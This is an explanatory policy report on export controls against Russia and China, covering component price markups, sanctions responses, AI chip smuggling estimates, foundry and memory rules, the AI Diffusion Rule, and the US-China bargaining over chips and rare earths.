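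Sellers charge Russia more because they risk American penalties and because Russian buyers have few alternatives. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that between 2021 and 2024 the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87 percent for Russian buyers, while prices of similar goods going elsewhere rose by 9 percent (The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025). Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions* reports from the same research that Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer, so the price of each had doubled (1.76 ÷ 0.87 = 2.02). Turkish sellers raised their prices on sanctioned goods by 25 to 55 percent compared with their other exports.

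Risinger and Hilgenstock found that in 2025 Russia paid about 300 percent more than China's other customers for goods under the same code, or about four times the price. But they found that across all its suppliers, Russia paid less than 50 percent above the world price for most of the war, and this premium appears to have fallen recently.

The two results differ because they use different benchmarks. Suppose China sells a component to most customers for $1, while the average world price under that code is $3. If Russia pays China $4, its premium is 300 percent over China's usual price and 33 percent over the world average. Part of the Chinese premium may also reflect better products. Russia was already paying a premium in 2021, and Risinger and Hilgenstock suggest the reason could have been a preference for higher quality, small orders or China's stronger bargaining position. They do not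 claim causation or statistical significance, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how they treat extreme prices.

The effect on a weapon's cost depends on how much of that cost is foreign electronics. Consider a missile that costs $1 million, including $100,000 of foreign electronics, and an attack drone that costs $50,000, half of it foreign electronics. These are round numbers for illustration, and real weapons will differ. If nothing else changes in price,

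new cost = old cost × (1 + electronics share × price increase)

The table shows what this does to a missile budget of $1 billion and a drone budget of $100 million.

| Increase in electronics prices | Cost of a missile | Missiles bought | Cost of a drone | Drones bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | 1,000 | $50,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | $1,050,000 | 952 | $62,500 | 1,600 |
| 87% | $1,087,000 | 919 | $71,750 | 1,393 |
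| 300% | $1,300,000 | 769 | $125,000 | 800 |

At the Bank of Finland's estimated 87 percent markup, the same budget buys Russia about 8 percent fewer missiles and 30 percent fewer drones. A government at war can also raise the budget, and another $87 million would pay for all 1,000 missiles. Higher prices alone are therefore a weak constraint on expensive weapons. Shortages can do more damage, because a factory cannot finish a million-dollar missile if it lacks one $5 chip.

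### Whether the controls failed

Those who call the controls a failure can point out that Russia had enough parts to launch 549 missiles and drones in a single night. They can also cite spending on priority goods, which by 2023 had recovered to within 10 percent of its old level, according to the Kyiv School of Economics' 2024 study. A brief on FREE Policy Briefs, a site for research on Eastern Europe, gives a higher figure for 2023 of $12.5 billion, 2 percent below the pre-war level. Other components were still down by close to 29 percent, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

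The KSE Institute's 2026 reports are much more favourable to the controls. Risinger and colleagues found that the value of Russia's priority imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period. The results differ largely because the 2024 study used records of individual shipments into Russia, while the 2026 reports rely on what exporting countries say they sent. Risinger and colleagues compared the two kinds of record and concluded that exporters report too little, and that China and Hong Kong are important sources of the gap. The reported fall of more than half is therefore probably overstated. The shipment records are the better source, but they have been incomplete since 2023, so nobody can repeat the 2024 study's measurement for later years.

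Because prices rose, the quantity of priority goods Russia bought must have fallen by more than its spending on them. If every priority good had risen in price by 87 percent, a 10 percent cut in spending would have left Russia with about half its former quantity (0.90 ÷ 1.87 = 0.48). That assumption is too strong, since the 87 percent applies only to Chinese goods and covers the years to 2024. Quantities fell while Russia's arms factories were expanding and needed more parts. It is unclear how much of the shortage reached those factories, because many of the same goods go into civilian products and the government could give arms makers priority.

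The evidence that parts arrive late is strongest for 2022, when imports fell to well under half their earlier average and Chinese sales recovered only towards the end of the year. Customs data contain almost no information about quality. The closest thing to evidence of lower quality is in machine tools. Russia used to buy nearly all its computer-controlled machine tools from Western and allied countries, which include the world's best producers. It now has little choice but to buy Chinese ones, at about four times the price others pay.

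The controls partly worked. They made Russian arms production more expensive and probably smaller than it would otherwise have been, but they came nowhere near stopping it. A Western chip found in a missile is weak evidence that the controls failed, because no control could keep out every item of a kind sold in shops around the world. Nobody can know exactly how much the controls reduced production, because that depends on how many weapons Russia would have built without them.

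### How governments responded

BIS put many of the trading companies on the Entity List. Of 30 companies outside Russia that it listed in early 2024 for helping to supply Russia, 16 were in Turkey, eight in China and four in the Emirates, with a few operating in more than one country, according to BakerHostetler. In August 2024 it added 42 entries in China and eight in Turkey, among others, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month BIS also tightened its rules on reselling electronics that carry an American company's brand, wherever they are made.

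The owner of a listed trading company can register a new one under another name. BIS responded in June 2024 by listing eight addresses in Hong Kong, so that suppliers needed a licence to sell to any company using them. It also added 522 customs codes to its restrictions on industrial goods, according to govinfo. Subsidiaries of listed companies are still not automatically covered while BIS keeps its ownership test suspended.

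Banks proved easier to influence than traders. In December 2023 President Biden authorised sanctions that could cut foreign banks off from the dollar if they handled payments for Russia's arms industry. In July 2024, according to press reports, a senior Treasury official sent the Indian Banks' Association a warning letter. India's sales of Tier 3.A goods to Russia had risen from a monthly average of at most $10 million in 2023 to $69 million in June 2024. They reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the threat of sanctions, though they think efforts to balance trade between India and Russia also played a part.

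In October 2024, BIS recommended that banks look more closely at export transactions that show warning signs, according to a guide on JD Supra. Anna Vlasyuk and her co-authors, writing for the Brussels think tank Bruegel, went further, proposing that banks monitor trade in controlled goods and block illicit payments, as they already do for money laundering. They also wanted manufacturers to adopt similar checks on their customers, and public investigations and fines to give companies a reason to comply. But banks see invoices and payment records, and a dishonest seller can misdescribe the goods on both.

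In June 2023, the EU gave itself the power to ban exports of particular goods to a whole country that serves as a route to Russia. It first used this power on 23 April 2026, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray, when it prohibited sales of computer-controlled machine tools and certain radios to Kyrgyzstan. Kyrgyz imports of sensitive goods from Europe had risen by almost 800 percent in the first ten months of 2025, according to Asia+'s *The European Union imposes sanctions against Kyrgyzstan*. The same sanctions package targeted 16 suppliers in countries such as China, the Emirates and Kazakhstan, and tightened export rules on 60 more organisations, according to the EU diplomatic service's *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted*. Waiting almost three years to use the power gave the trade through Kyrgyzstan time to grow, and a ban on one country encourages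 traders to route goods through another.

### American and European policy in late 2026

The EU continued to add restrictions during 2026. A package in July dealt mainly with oil, gas and finance (Ukraine's Ministry of Energy, 2026). On 12 October, EU foreign ministers added about 1,600 names to their sanctions list, the largest addition of the war (Meduza, *EU approves largest expansion of sanctions list against Russia*, 2026). Over half have links to ballistic missile production. The 826 companies among them supply goods including semiconductors, radars and navigation equipment (Pro TV Chișinău, *UE aprobă cel mai mare pachet de sancțiuni individuale împotriva Rusiei*). The EU froze their assets and barred Europeans from providing them with money or goods.

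Press reports called the October listings the EU's 22nd package, but the European Commission used that number for a separate proposal in November. The proposal would ban transactions with about 60 Russian banks and restrict payment networks, including some in third countries, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*.

The United States moved the other way. In September President Trump signed the Lindsey Graham Act, which threatened Russia and the main buyers of its energy with tariffs and sanctions. The next month he waived much of it, including a 500 percent tariff on Russia and sanctions on its leading banks, according to MLex's *US hits the brakes on Russia sanctions law, waiving tariffs, enforcement*. The Treasury also licensed sales of Russian diesel worldwide until April 2027, according to Miyares's *Inside the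 legal design of America's Russia sanctions U-turn*.

These changes to financial sanctions and tariffs did not change the EAR's licence requirements for Russia. But extra income from diesel helps Russia pay the higher prices for electronics that the controls cause.

Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* reports that in July 2026 BIS also moved the Emirates, a country on the supply route, into a favoured country group, citing close military and commercial ties. The main new privileges go only to approved users, such as government agencies and certain American-headquartered AI companies, which limits the risk of diversion to Russia.

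Washington had hoped business deals would help end the war. In September 2026, American envoys offered investment in Russian oil and titanium, the return of American airlines to Russian airspace and renewed pipeline gas sales to Europe, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Les États-Unis écartent les accords commerciaux avec la Russie* (2026). None of the offers involved electronics. The Russians showed little interest at talks in Abu Dhabi in November, and by the end of the month the Americans had set the offers aside to concentrate on territory and security. Moscow expects a general settlement to bring sanctions relief that would let private companies return.

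Smaller exchanges are also possible. The United States has eased sanctions on Belarusian companies in return for the release of political prisoners, and Trump reportedly approved the same approach for Russia, according to Mondaq's *The Trump Administration Considers Sanctions Relief For Russia*.

American, European and Ukrainian officials met on 4 December to agree on positions before new peace talks, and the European Commission declared them "fully aligned and fully prepared" (Fenbert 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). If a settlement led Washington to lift its export controls but the EU kept its own, European companies would still need permission under EU and national law to sell to Russia, while American manufacturers, which made most of the foreign parts RUSI identified in 2022, could supply Russian buyers directly.

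## Smuggled chips, foundries and third countries, 2023 to 2025

Advanced computing power kept reaching China after BIS corrected its chip thresholds in October 2023. Smugglers moved Nvidia servers through Southeast Asia, dies that TSMC had made for a Chinese design company ended up in Huawei processors, and Chinese firms could still buy high-bandwidth memory, which no American rule yet restricted. BIS issued new rules on foundries and memory in December 2024 and January 2025. The government relied mainly on prosecutions to fight smuggling, and in January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration also tried to require a licence to export AI chips almost anywhere.

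### How servers reached China

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the California server maker Super Micro Computer, and two associates with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The indictment does not name the manufacturer, but AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) links the defendants to Super Micro.

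The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme. The defendants allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order servers in its own name, and the company claimed in its paperwork that it would use them itself. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them to its site in Taiwan before delivering them to the company. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. The Southeast Asian company ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors say that at least $510 million of them went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

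American suppliers could send such servers to much of Southeast Asia without a licence, unless the buyer had a Chinese parent. The conspirators therefore needed only a plausible local customer and a way to pass inspections. According to the indictment, they filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas, which the manufacturer's auditors inspected in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, surveillance cameras recorded Ting-Wei Sun, whom prosecutors call a "fixer", and a broker peeling off serial-number labels with a hair dryer and sticking them on replicas.

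A December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news site, had already found smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers in China onto other machines. The policy analyst Gregory Allen cited the investigation in written testimony to the House science committee. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels will miss the copied numbers.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw denies the charges, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026), and the third defendant was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three men. The plea is strong evidence that a scheme existed, but a court has yet to decide what part Liaw played.

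Smaller operators also took part. Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling. According to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. Researchers who used the plea agreement could count only 1,776 chips that had probably reached China, so the dollar value of a case can be a poor guide to how many chips the buyers received.

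### Estimating the total

Prosecutors know only about the schemes they uncover, so researchers have had to estimate the rest. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies abroad, order large volumes and pass some of the chips on. The paper runs the model many times, drawing each unknown, such as the number of fronts or the size of their orders, at random from a range of plausible values. The median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a plausible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

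CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considered these figures unreliable.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, extends the estimate to the end of 2025 in *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts each chip as the number of H100s with the same 8-bit speed, so a newer chip counts as more than one. The median number of physical chips is 466,000, and the range is 211,000 to 1.1 million.

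Epoch AI built the estimate from both ends of the trade. For the supply end, its researchers listed the publicly alleged cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that: Super Micro, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that press investigators suspected of having imported far more chips than its data centres held. The researchers discounted the cases for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled the result up for smuggling that nobody had noticed:

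total smuggled = chips from known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

Most of the uncertainty comes from the share of smuggling that investigators have uncovered, which Epoch AI put at 10 to 80 percent, with a median of 25. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent. The evidence does not show which total is right. Epoch AI based its median partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and chip smuggling may be easier or harder to detect.

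On the demand side, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each handled. Following CNAS, they assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The lowest values give about 7,800 chips, and the highest give 1.8 million. Such extremes are very unlikely in the model, but they explain the estimate's long upper tail.

The two methods gave medians of 530,000 (range 180,000 to 1.6 million) and 700,000 (range 230,000 to 2.3 million). The first relies mostly on the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases and the second mostly on press reports about Chinese sellers, so their rough agreement lends the estimate some support, though the very wide ranges limit it. The similarity between Epoch AI's estimate and CNAS's is weaker evidence than it appears, because Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

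According to Epoch AI, the alleged cases alone, at nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, equal roughly a quarter of the compute that China bought legally or produced itself. A quarter of the *other* compute is a fifth of the total, because 0.25 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.20. The same ratio implies that China got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from other sources, which gives these shares:

| Measure of smuggling to the end of 2025 | Smuggled (H100-equivalents) | From other sources | Smuggled share of China's total |
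|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly alleged cases | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 20% |
| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 1.2 million | 35% |
| Top of Epoch AI's range | 1.6 million | 1.2 million | 57% |

None of these figures includes chips that Chinese companies rented in data centres abroad.

Customs records offer a separate check on smuggling. A September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's research collection *Geopolitics of AI* compares Chinese and Malaysian trade data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, so importers there had less reason than the exporters to hide them. The gap is consistent with smuggling on that scale but does not prove it, because two countries' records also differ for innocent reasons, such as different treatment of goods in transit.

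BIS issued guidance in May 2025 on how suppliers could recognise diversion. CNAS went further, proposing that sellers notify BIS of every export and resale of a controlled chip, and that chip designers add software that would let an owner prove a chip was not in China. Such a check might have exposed the dummy servers, since a replica has no working chip to respond.

### Hardware fingerprints in Chinese models

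Researchers have also looked for restricted chips by examining the models that Chinese companies publish. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) presented what they called the first concrete public evidence that leading Chinese laboratories, notably Tencent's, used such chips. On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads a group called Unemployment Labs, published a more technical test.

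Before training a model, developers fill it with random starting numbers. Software generates these from a single value, the seed, and divides the work among the chip's processing units, so the pattern depends on how many units the chip has. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives an example from DePue: with 48 workers, one fills positions 1, 49 and 97, and with 40, one fills positions 1, 41 and 81. Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, have 132 units, and their successors, the Blackwell chips, have 148 or 152. Training changes most of the starting numbers, but some survive, including those reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data.

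DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and layout. He found Blackwell patterns in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026. He ran the recovered seed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a physical Blackwell chip, which exactly reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers. A Hopper chip could not reproduce them. Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that the method also identified the right hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

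Few outsiders have checked the work. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026), a Vietnamese report, notes that DePue says unnamed senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic verified the results. Two days after publication, the public code covered only five sets of weights, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. An AMD processor with about half its units switched off can also produce the Blackwell layouts. DePue ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the other five models. AMD's chip is also under export controls, so the companies' access to it would be no less of a problem for Washington.

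The larger difficulty is that, even if DePue is right, the fingerprint identifies only the chip that generated the starting numbers. A company could then train the model on other hardware. The researchers also wrote that their findings "do not establish where the chips were located", according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). Chinese companies could apparently rent Blackwell chips abroad legally at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

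American officials had said where Chinese AI companies' chips were, but had not published evidence. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* cites an official who told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were believed to be in Inner Mongolia. In July Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and of using others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. DePue's results support the officials' claims about the type of chip, but do not show whether the chips were smuggled or rented. Either route could have supplied the roughly 12,000 chips that he estimates the training runs needed, which is less than 3 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips.

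### TSMC's dies in Huawei processors

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier, alerted the American government. According to Reuters, TSMC also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, because a chip it had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Huawei processor. Sophgo denied having any business with Huawei.

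Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, estimated that TSMC had made almost three million dies of the matching design, most of them probably for Huawei. Huawei's next processor, the Ascend 910C, joins two such dies and has a TPP of about 12,500, or 79 percent of an H100's. If Huawei could use 2.9 million dies, it could build 1.45 million processors, equal to about 1.1 million H100s. The real figure must be lower, because packaging ruins some dies and every processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. Even so, one undetected TSMC customer may have given China as much computing power as all the smugglers in Epoch AI's median estimate.

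The Huawei rules of 2020 already prohibited this trade, but they depended on what the foundry knew. A foundry receives a design file and payment from a customer and may never see the finished product. BIS first acted by letter. In November 2024, according to press reports, it ordered TSMC to stop sending Chinese customers advanced chips of the kind used in AI.

The general rule followed in mid-January 2025, with compliance due on 31 January. It requires foundries to presume that any logic chip they make at the 16/14-nanometre generation or below is a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry can overcome the presumption if BIS's rules recognise the chip's designer as approved or authorised, or if the company that packages the chip confirms that the finished product contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager must be either the foundry itself, working outside China and other embargoed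 destinations, or a firm on BIS's approved list. For products without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

BIS chose a measure that a foundry can work out from its own production data:

estimated transistors = transistors per square millimetre for the process × die area

If a process fits 90 million transistors into a square millimetre, a 500-square-millimetre die counts as 45 billion transistors and fails the test. Two 200-square-millimetre dies would each count as 18 billion and pass, but if the packager joins them in one product, they count as 36 billion and fail. Most phone processors stay below the limit, while the H100 has 80 billion transistors. TPP, by contrast, depends on how the designer arranged the circuits, which a dishonest customer can misreport.

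BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List at the same time. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The next month BIS warned companies around the world about Huawei's Ascend processors. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the warning relied on a general prohibition against selling, storing or using an item while knowing that it was made or supplied in violation of the controls. A customer outside China who bought an Ascend server could therefore be violating American law.

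The rule made front companies harder to use, because an unknown Chinese designer could no longer simply describe its chip as harmless. But it still treated designers from friendly countries as more trustworthy, and a front company can register in those countries too. The remote access rule of November 2026 tightened this part. Foundries must now check who directly or indirectly owns their customers, and the presumptions have changed for designers in countries that need licences, according to The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

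### High-bandwidth memory and chipmaking tools

Huawei also needed memory for its processors. The 2023 chip thresholds did not cover memory, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory sold separately were not subject to export controls. Chinese companies saw that this might change, and Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling the memory from Samsung.

On 2 December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the control list as entry 3A090.c. The test is

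memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres

and anything above 2 needs a licence for China. A stack of the generation called HBM3 delivers about 819 gigabytes a second from roughly 115 square millimetres, so it scores about 7. BIS said that every type then in production exceeded the threshold. A licence exception allows some sales of older memory, with a density below 3.3, under conditions meant to keep it out of Chinese AI chips.

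South Korean companies make most of this memory, so BIS also applied the foreign direct product rule to it. The control did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. After December 2024, a Chinese company could not buy new memory stacks for a domestic AI chip, but it could still buy an H20 that contained the same kind of memory. BIS therefore restricted China's ability to make AI chips more tightly than its ability to buy weaker American ones.

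The same package added controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, many of them for the etching and deposition steps that are also used to make stacked memory. It also added 140 names to the Entity List, including the Chinese toolmakers Naura and Piotech. Earlier rules had mostly restricted chip factories, which could turn to domestic toolmakers for replacements. Listing the toolmakers made it harder for them to buy the foreign components their machines need. BIS did not list ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's largest maker of working memory and the company best placed to produce high-bandwidth memory at home.

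The package also included the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment. BIS exempted shipments from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, as it had exempted members of the coalition against Russia. It did not exempt South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia, which make tools or host factories that American toolmakers use. Without the rule, a company could have moved production there to escape American licensing. The rule did not close the gap on servicing by Dutch and Japanese engineers.

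### The AI Diffusion Rule

These rules did little about the third countries through which smuggled servers passed, or about Chinese companies renting chips there. A week before it left office, the Biden administration tried to address both with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide but relaxed the requirement according to how much Washington trusted the destination and the operator. Mondaq lists 19 low-risk destinations (the United States and 18 partners) and 25 embargoed ones, with all others in a middle tier.

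| Tier | Examples | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Britain, Japan, Taiwan, Germany | Generally unrestricted |
| Middle | India, Israel, Poland, Singapore | Approval up to a national quota |
| Embargoed | China, Russia | Effectively prohibited |

An ordinary middle-tier country had a cumulative quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s. Each buyer could also receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, that did not count toward the quota. A country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on security and export controls.

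Large cloud companies with headquarters in low-risk countries could apply for trusted status, which let them build data centres in middle-tier countries without drawing on national quotas. Each had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing in low-risk countries and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. Operators had to submit plans to limit Chinese equipment in their data centres and supply chains, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025).

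The quotas and percentages together favoured American cloud companies. One with the equivalent of a million H100s could put 70,000 of them in Poland, more than Poland's national quota. A Polish company could seek trusted status under a larger separate allowance, but it would have to meet American security and reporting conditions.

The rule also created the first export controls on model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s about 117 days at full theoretical speed. Weights that anyone could download were exempt, and BIS planned to raise the threshold as open models improved. BIS reasoned that an adversary who copied a finished model's weights would get the benefit of the training without needing the chips. The control would not have affected models that Chinese companies developed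 themselves.

Supporters argued that chip-by-chip enforcement could not keep up with smuggling. A quota would limit how many chips could leak through any one country, and the conditions would give BIS regular reports on where chips were. Rhodium Group similarly argued that the rule created leverage, because the restriction applied everywhere and cloud companies had to accept American tracking requirements to win an exemption. Several AI companies backed the rule. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, asked BIS to make it stricter by lowering the limit for small orders.

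Most chipmakers, cloud companies and affected governments opposed the rule. Nvidia and AMD argued that restricted countries might turn to China for their AI technology. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us", according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. The European Commission objected that EU members should be able to buy the chips without limits. The rule had put 17 of the EU's 27 countries in the middle tier, although all 27 trade freely with one another.

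The warning that the quotas would push countries toward Chinese chips was weak in the short run. Huawei struggled to meet demand in China and had just lost access to TSMC and to new foreign memory, so it had few chips to sell to Poland or India. The argument is stronger over a decade, because governments that doubt American supply have a reason to help build an alternative. The quotas were also poorly targeted at smuggling, since they would certainly have limited legitimate national projects, while a smuggler with several shell companies might have used the small-order allowance many times.

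The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS said that the rule burdened companies, "stifled American innovation" and insulted countries by giving them second-tier status, according to *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (Swanson, 2025). The rule stayed in the regulations, so for eighteen months exporters relied on BIS's promise not to enforce it. The older controls on China, its companies abroad and about 40 countries remained in use.

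In February 2026 the Commerce Department circulated a draft replacement that again tied the level of scrutiny to the amount of computing power (Tom's Hardware, *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*). Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Medium-sized buyers would have had to accept inspections, and anyone installing 200,000 or more in one country would have needed an agreement between governments and had to invest in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft in March.

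BIS finally deleted the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted remote access to chips, and said that the earlier rule "has never been enforced". The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes its title from the resemblance between the two rules. Both reach data centres far outside China, but the new rule has no national quotas and no control on model weights.

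## Chip controls as a bargaining matter with Beijing, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again in return for a share of the revenue, and then opened the way for sales of a chip nearly seven times as powerful. Meanwhile, China responded to American controls by restricting exports of metals that American factories need. By the end of October 2025, each government was suspending its rules in exchange for the other doing the same.

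### The H20, from ban to revenue share

Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to fit just under the October 2023 thresholds. On 9 April 2025 the US government told the company that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip with the same memory speed or link speed. The 2023 formulas had left out both features. Officials cited the risk that Chinese buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer, and said a few days later that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on stock it had built up for Chinese customers and could not easily sell elsewhere.

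In mid-July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20 after all. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, called the H20 Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. He also said that the sales were part of a trade deal under which China would resume shipments of rare-earth magnets. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because if selling the H20 strengthened the American position, the April ban had been a mistake whatever China did about magnets, whereas granting licences in exchange for magnets meant giving up something Washington valued.

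In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales to China to secure licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Lawyers pointed out that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. At the end of the month, Nvidia told investors that the government had still not issued a regulation to implement the arrangement.

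Beijing then made the question nearly irrelevant by discouraging purchases of the H20. On 31 July China's internet regulator had already summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors" for tracking it or shutting it down remotely, which Nvidia denied. Officials pressed Chinese companies to justify buying the H20 when domestic chips were available, and in September the regulator reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying another Nvidia product made for China. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the US government's 15 percent share would have been about $7.5 million.

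### China's counter-control

China's strongest position is in rare earths, metals that manufacturers use in small amounts to make powerful magnets. Two of them, dysprosium and terbium, keep magnets strong at high temperatures, which matters in electric cars, jet engines and missiles. In 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's magnet rare earths and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Refining is the chokepoint because most ore mined elsewhere goes to China for processing.

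In early April 2025, days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Licences came slowly, and by June some carmakers in the United States and Europe had stopped production lines for lack of magnets. Washington retaliated in late May by requiring licences for chip-design software bound for China. It dropped that requirement in early July, after the two governments agreed in London to ease both sets of restrictions. A few days later, it also lifted its control on the H20 to get minerals.

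The next exchange began with the BIS affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. BIS had good administrative reasons for the rule, because companies on the Entity List could buy through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company that listed parties own 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026) explains that BIS adds together the stakes of different owners and applies the strictest requirements that any of them faces.

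If two listed companies hold 30 and 25 percent of a Chinese electronics distributor, their combined stake is 55 percent, so an American supplier now needs a licence to sell to the distributor. If the company with the 25 percent stake is subject to a foreign direct product rule, that rule also covers the distributor's purchases of foreign-made goods. A supplier who knows that a listed company owns part of a customer, but not how much, has to find out or apply for a licence.

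The rule applied to companies outside China too. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belongs to the Chinese group Wingtech, which BIS had listed in December 2024. The Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's decisions on 30 September, citing concerns about its management. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese packaging plant, and within weeks European carmakers warned of shortages.

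On 9 October China announced a much larger set of rare-earth controls. It added five metals and new restrictions on technology, and for the first time it claimed authority over rare-earth products that foreign companies make abroad. The design closely followed American rules.

| | American rules | China's rules of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Home content that brings a foreign-made product under control | Usually 25% of its value | 0.1% of its value, for magnets and certain other rare-earth materials |
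| Foreign goods made with home technology | Covered by the foreign direct product rule | Covered if made with Chinese mining, refining or magnet-making technology |
| Companies that listed parties own | Covered at 50% ownership | Covered at 50% ownership |
| Advanced chips | Strict limits on factories at 16/14 nanometres or below | Case-by-case review of rare earths for chips at 14 nanometres or below |

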